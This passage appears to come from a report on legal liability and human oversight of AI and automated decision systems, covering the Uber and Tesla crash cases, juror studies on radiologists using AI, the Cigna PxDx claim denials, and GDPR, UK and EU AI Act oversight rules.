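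Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on her and that Uber escaped all legal liability. But Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A settlement doesn't establish fault, but the company did have to deal with the family's claim.

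Vasquez therefore fits only part of Elish's definition. She had enough control to prevent the death and was not doing her job, so it was reasonable to blame her. Htin sees the streaming as a natural result of passive monitoring, in which a bored brain looks for stimulation. Boredom on that trip can't explain it, because the show was already playing when the car reached a public road. Months of uneventful trips might explain it, since Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber should have expected its drivers' attention to fade. Vasquez does fit Elish's account in that she alone faced criminal charges, although the company's decisions had left her as almost the only protection. Those decisions came from engineers and managers, which may have made it difficult to build a criminal case against any one of them.

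### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil juries can divide fault by percentage, as one did in 2025 between a driver and the carmaker Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

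In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, the driver, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, much more than McGee's share, even though the jury placed most of the fault on McGee.

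Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The company argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies in its brief that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

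The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises their brief. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

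McGee had more choice than Vasquez, because he was driving his own car and nobody had hired him to watch it. Yet the manufacturer faced a verdict only in his case, partly because Herzberg's family settled, so no jury had to decide how much of her death was Uber's fault.

### The reviewer's double bind

Reviewers can face blame whichever way they decide. Htin describes social workers who use risk scores in child welfare. If they override a low-risk score and split up a family without good reason, or override a high-risk score and a child dies, people may say they ignored the data. If they follow a score that turns out to be biased, people may say they enforced the bias.

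Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how jurors might judge such disagreements. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's role varied:

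| What participants read about the AI | Held radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist considerably more for disagreeing with an AI that was right, but only slightly less for making the same mistake as the AI. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but much less of it in the lung cancer case. A radiologist has good reason to dismiss some alarms from an AI that often raises false ones, and jurors can't take this into account unless somebody tells them.

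Doctors may reduce their risk of liability by following an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

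These results suggest that liability encourages doctors to defer to alarms in particular. Suppose an AI marks a spot that the radiologist thinks is harmless. If the radiologist ignores it and is wrong, the patient may sue, and the AI's mark will be evidence against the radiologist. If the radiologist orders another scan and the spot is harmless, the patient loses some time and is unlikely to sue. Ordering the scan is therefore safer for the radiologist, even when it isn't best for the patient. The radiologist doesn't face this pressure when the AI marks nothing.

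Both experiments measured the opinions of people who read short descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a discussion with other jurors. They don't show that doctors actually change their decisions. In the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier, many preferred to use risk scores they doubted, which suggests that professionals think about their own exposure. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, so fear of liability evidently doesn't always lead people to defer to AI.

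### Meaningful human control

Requiring a person to be present may achieve little if that person can still have little control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for control that is good enough to support responsibility. They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which Matthias also drew.

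The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Uber's engineers surely wanted the car to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed. But the software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of Herzberg's movements each time it reclassified her. The car therefore failed to track the engineers' reason, and would have failed even with an attentive driver.

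The second is *tracing*, which means that what a system does should be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. This person may be a designer, manager or operator. A sleepy operator who approves every plan doesn't qualify just because their name is in the log. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that somebody must have the power to suspend the system.

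A system can satisfy these conditions without a person approving each action. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line does what its engineers want, for reasons they understand. The control-room tool that keeps disconnecting the same small district fails the tracking condition, even if an operator approves every plan, because the need to share hardship fairly has no effect on its plans.

The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Uber wanted to avoid both collisions and needless hard braking, and its one-second delay responded to the second. Somebody still has to decide which reasons take priority. The tracing condition is also hard to meet in large organisations, where one team may understand the model, another the hospital and a third the law. It gives a company a reason to appoint somebody who understands enough of all three.

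### Does clear responsibility come at the cost of explainability?

Giving people more influence over an AI might make it harder to say afterwards who caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this creates an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. When a person makes one choice at the end, an investigator can see what that person contributed. In a back-and-forth exchange, the person's answers change what the machine does next and the machine's questions change how the person thinks, so it may be impossible to say whose contribution led to the error.

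However, they use "explainability" in two senses. In the first, it means that people understand a system better because they take part in its intermediate steps. There is then a trade-off, because more involvement improves explainability but makes responsibility less clear. In the second, it means that an investigator can explain what the person contributed to the result. More involvement reduces this kind of explainability and also makes responsibility less clear, so there is no trade-off.

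They also equate predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess, but a good player with a record of the game can often find the move that lost it. Suppose an operator and a switching tool revise a plan five times, and the final plan overloads a line. If the log shows that the operator told the tool in the second round to ignore that line's limit, the overload is easy to explain.

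The machines in the formal model are deterministic, so an investigator could rerun the session with a different answer in the second round. The tool might then ask new questions in the third round, and nobody would know how the operator would have answered them. This difficulty affects only some errors, and good records reduce it. The trade-off is therefore a tendency that designers can weaken.

### Who should pay

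Courts can award compensation even when nobody can establish who caused a harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had been exposed by several employers, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords held that each employer should pay in proportion to the risk it had created, so one that accounted for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30% of the damages.

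Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma within months, allowing victims to claim the full amount from any one of the employers, who could then seek contributions from the others. If an employer has gone bankrupt, the victim loses that employer's share under the court's rule, but the remaining employers cover it under Parliament's. The same question of who bears the missing share would arise if a hospital had used an AI from a start-up that no longer exists.

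A legal system can place liability on the reviewer, on the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI) or on the provider that supplies it:

| Who pays | Why this might prevent harm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | They see the case and can stop the error | They control neither the tool nor their workload, and may defer to protect themselves |
| Deployer | It decides on staffing, time limits and thresholds | It often can't inspect or repair the model |
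| Provider | One repair can protect every customer | It doesn't control how customers use the tool, and may withdraw a useful product |

US courts often judge carelessness using Judge Learned Hand's formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose two more operators would cost the power company $4,000 a week and stop 20 more wrong plans a week, each of which would do $500 of damage on average. The company would be negligent not to hire them, because they would prevent $10,000 of damage a week. The existing operator has no comparable precaution to take, since thoroughly reviewing all 1,000 plans would take 100 hours a week.

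Htin argues that the formula breaks down if an AI detects patterns that people can't see, because the burden of checking it approaches infinity. This is true if a doctor tries to check the AI by looking at the same image. But the hospital could also order a different test or compare the AI's past results with biopsies, and it can still use the formula to judge whether those checks are worth the burden.

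Strict liability makes a provider pay for harm from a defective product even if the provider was careful. Htin prefers negligence, partly because strict liability might discourage innovation. The same dispute arises in the Tesla appeal. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

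Liability gives a provider a reason to fix its product, but the provider doesn't receive all the benefits of a good one. If an AI reduces missed cancers from 15 to 5 in every 100, a provider that had to pay for all 5 would get no credit for the 10 it prevented. Limiting liability to defects reduces this problem, as long as courts don't treat every error as a defect.

### The EU's new product liability rules

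The European Union applies strict liability to defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to show that the provider was careless.

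Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult, so the directive allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. Htin writes that a court must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to explain. Under the directive, however, the victim must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

A human reviewer doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim. If a defective AI misses a tumour and a careless radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim the full amount from the provider, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury's division of fault limited Tesla's share of the compensation to a third.

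The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose benefits an AI had wrongly stopped. It also deals mainly with manufacturers and importers, so a claim that a hospital gave its radiologists too little time would still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

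### Judging the whole arrangement

If courts examine the software and the reviewer separately, both may appear adequate even though they work badly together. Elish describes this problem in aviation. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone, even if few pilots could have managed the handover.

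Htin proposes broader duties for deployers and developers. A deployer would be negligent if it gave a person a reviewing job without designing that job around human abilities. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. But a company can formally follow a standard and still have reviewers who catch very little.

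A court could ask for evidence of how well the review works. Suppose the power company tests ten operators with planted errors and finds that they catch 40% under their normal workload but 80% when they have enough time. An operator who misses a real error under that workload has probably done no worse than most operators would. The workload also lets 30 of the 50 wrong plans through each week instead of 10, so it accounts for 20 of those 30. Nobody can tell whether a particular outage would have happened anyway, but a court that followed the 2006 asbestos ruling could hold the company liable for two-thirds of the loss.

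Such a rule might discourage companies from testing their reviewers, because victims' lawyers could use the results. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. The tests would also help identify reviewers who do deserve blame. If nine of ten operators catch an error under the same workload, and the tenth misses it while watching television, the workload does not explain the mistake.

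## What the law requires of human oversight

Courts usually ask who was responsible after something has gone wrong, but other laws require a person's involvement beforehand. Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts important decisions that a computer makes about people by itself, so it has to define when a person has really taken part. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to ensure that people can oversee certain AI systems and to appoint people to do so. It therefore has to define what oversight involves.

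### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for somebody or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

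The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because a company can have an employee sign each decision or leave the final step to another company. The main ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it held about her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

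If only the lender counted as the decision-maker, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The difficult question was whether a score is a decision, since it was clear that a computer had produced the score and that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, keep or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the key finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA, which produced the score, therefore needed one of the three legal grounds for automated decisions, even though the bank refused the loan.

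The court set no percentage for "strongly". The test also makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while another investigates each of them and lends to 30%. The same score could be an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second.

The Dutch benefits model described earlier is harder to classify. Officials didn't see its scores, so they could not use them when deciding whether a family was entitled to a benefit. But the scores determined who had to wait for a manual review, sometimes for months. A court could treat that selection as a significant decision in itself.

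### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can also specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, which cases count as meaningful involvement.

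The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. If an official approved a thousand cases without reading them, the decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test, because the official could have rejected each one, though they probably would under the ordinary test.

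The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the result
- be able to influence the result
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
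- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Human involvement is assessed for each decision, so if an office checks 100 of 1,000 refusals, the other 900 are still solely automated. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The ICO wants organisations to record what the person did. It consulted on the guidance until 29 May 2026 and plans to use it for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

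Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 the UK has generally allowed automated decisions with safeguards, where it used to ban them with narrow exceptions. A company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The change gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person decided. When the stricter limits don't apply, for example, a lender may find it cheaper to admit that its refusals are automated and staff an appeals desk than to pay people to review every refusal.

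### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on how the US health insurer Cigna reviewed some of its claims. A system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

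At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate. Spending one minute on each of her claims would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

Cigna disputes this account and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their positions. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of valid claims. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is simpler than most AI, but the legal question is the same whether a system uses a list or a neural network.

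Patients sued Cigna in California over coverage denials made with an algorithm. They relied on their insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and on a state law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed both claims to continue. Cigna had argued that doctors made the decisions because they used the algorithm. The judge replied that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

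At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge dismissed the patients' separate claim for the unpaid benefits. Therefore, even if every denial was correct, an insurer could still break its promise that a doctor will decide. The case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable running into 2027.

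European law doesn't cover these denials, but they are a useful test of it. Under the ICO's draft criteria, a doctor who never opens the file has not taken the relevant data into account. The guidance does say that a system applying a simple rule set by a person may not be making a decision of its own, and Cigna might argue that this describes its system because people wrote the list. But the guidance's example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards, which involves no judgement about the customer, whereas whether a blood test was necessary depends on the patient.

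### What would show that a person decided

An average time can hide large differences. If Cigna's doctors had spent two minutes on 1% of the claims and no time on the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. About 3,000 patients would then have had a real review and 297,000 would not. A court would need the time spent on each claim, along with other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it isn't enough alone |
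|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | That nobody could have read the file | A long time may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted |
| A log of documents opened | That the reviewer had the facts | Opening a file isn't the same as reading it |
| How often reviewers override | That they can and do disagree | A good system needs few overrides, and careless reviewers may override at random |
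| Written reasons | That somebody considered this case | People can paste in standard text or have an AI write it |
| Planted errors | Whether the review changes wrong results | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The override rate is the easiest figure for auditors to obtain, but it is easy to misread. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). VioGén is a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, and police officers followed it in 95% of cases. In the control room, a perfect operator would also approve 95% of the tool's recommendations, because 95% of them are sound. An operator who approved a random 95% would have the same override rate but catch only about 2 or 3 of the 50 errors.

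Testing reviewers with planted errors comes closest to showing whether they have real influence on the result, which is the legal question. Reviewers who would have signed the opposite result just as readily had no such influence. At Cigna, a test could include claims that don't match the company's list of accepted treatments for each diagnosis, but whose files clearly justify the treatment. Doctors who denied all of these claims would just be applying the list, however long they took.

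### The AI Act's duties

Article 22 wouldn't apply to most of the control room's work, because a switching plan is not a decision about an individual based on personal data. The AI Act could apply, because it covers systems the EU considers "high-risk", including some in critical infrastructure.

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

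| Article 14 requires that they can | In the control room, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The manual states that the tool is unreliable in ice storms, and a display shows when its data are out of date |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes plans that looked sound but were wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator knows whether "90% safe" refers to one line or the whole grid |
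| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can reject a plan and switch by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button leaves the grid in a stable arrangement, not halfway through a switching sequence |

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In the flight-simulator study described earlier, teaching people about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The safe-state requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a tool may not be able to bring a grid with a hot line to a safe state just by stopping.

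Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system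 in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. An operator given 2.4 minutes for a review that takes six might argue that the company has not provided the "necessary support", but the company could respond that the operator was trained and had a working stop button.

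For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a *safety component* in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that relieves overloaded power lines probably qualifies, since its failure could endanger people and property. A demand forecast that a company uses only to buy electricity probably doesn't, but its status is less clear if it also feeds the software that looks for overloads. The Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but that right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, so residents of a district whose power was cut couldn't rely on it.

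None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure (National Law Review; Leaseurope), and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

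### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of either law. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, keep monitoring it, train its operators, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't govern private power companies. Neither the voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology nor New York's reporting order requires utilities to have a person approve what their AI does.

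California came closest to requiring human approval in critical infrastructure. Senate Bill 833 would have required a person to monitor certain AI systems in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The bill covered energy, water, transport, emergency services and other sectors, but only where a state agency ran or controlled the infrastructure, so it would not have applied to a private electricity company.

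The bill also had a large exception. If the agency's own oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. An earlier version exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise. Some exception was necessary, because nobody can approve actions that take milliseconds. But prior approval disrupts almost any system bought for its speed, so the later wording could have exempted many of the cases the bill was written for.

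The state Senate passed the bill on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), and it then went to the Assembly. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the state fire agency already had people overseeing its AI tools but couldn't estimate the cost. The analysis put the possible cost of the bill's assessments and reports at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. On 13 August 2026 the bill was held in committee, which effectively ended its chances for that session.

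### Green's argument against oversight policies

Laws like these may do harm if people can't perform the oversight they require. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, made this case in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. In outline:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise an algorithm's bad outputs and correct them.
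2. Research shows that people often can't. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and may add biases of their own.
3. The policies therefore often fail to provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem too faulty or controversial.
5. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.
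6. Oversight policies can therefore legitimise faulty systems and protect the people who chose them.

The second premise is often true, but people's performance varies widely. The call screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, while most radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong ones. The fourth premise has some support from the experiment in which people preferred an algorithm they could adjust, but its participants were individuals choosing for themselves, not legislators.

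Whether a policy of human review reduces errors depends on what the agency would do without it. Suppose staff working by hand get 10% of cases wrong, an algorithm alone gets 20% wrong, and the algorithm with human review gets 15% wrong. If the promise of review persuades the legislature to allow the algorithm, the policy raises the error rate from 10% to 15%. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the policy lowers it from 20% to 15%. Michigan's MIDAS system ran without review in many cases, so agencies don't always need to promise review in order to use an algorithm.

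### What the Supervisor's paper asks for

One reply to Green is that the law should set standards for oversight instead of giving up on it. The EDPS lists four conditions, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm.

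A reviewer can have the formal power to override an algorithm without being free to use it, as in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Human oversight of Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because of the employees' intentions. The scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where they differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more. Cigna may have created similar pressure with monthly scorecards that showed its doctors how many PxDx cases they had handled.

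Reviewers' intentions are hard to legislate for, and Articles 14 and 26 don't mention them. Training reviewers in fairness may not be enough. In an EU study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, described by the EDPS, reviewers were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A regulator can check what a company rewards more easily than what reviewers intend, for example by asking whether reviewers who often override the AI lose pay or promotion.

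Standards can also become a checklist that a company meets on paper while its reviewers catch 10% of errors. The EDPS therefore calls for common measures of how well oversight performs, and for institutions to evaluate and approve systems before deployment. Green similarly proposes that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. Such a test would have exposed a job that allows 1.2 seconds per case. It would need repeating, since attention and skill can fade.

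Approval before deployment also forces an agency to consider whether any reviewer could make the system acceptable. The EDPS argues that some systems, such as those supposed to read job applicants' emotions, should be rejected outright. If the software can't measure what it is supposed to measure, a reviewer has no sound basis for correcting it.

Another reply to Green is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Somebody who loses a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person who can change the result, even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes. This supports a right to be heard more than a requirement that a person approve every decision. The GDPR and the UK Act both provide for human intervention on request.

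However, an appeal can be as empty as the original review. ProPublica's report describes Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

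Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of the wrongly denied patients appealed, appeals would correct at most 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. An insurer that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would also have to re-examine a sample of uncontested denials.
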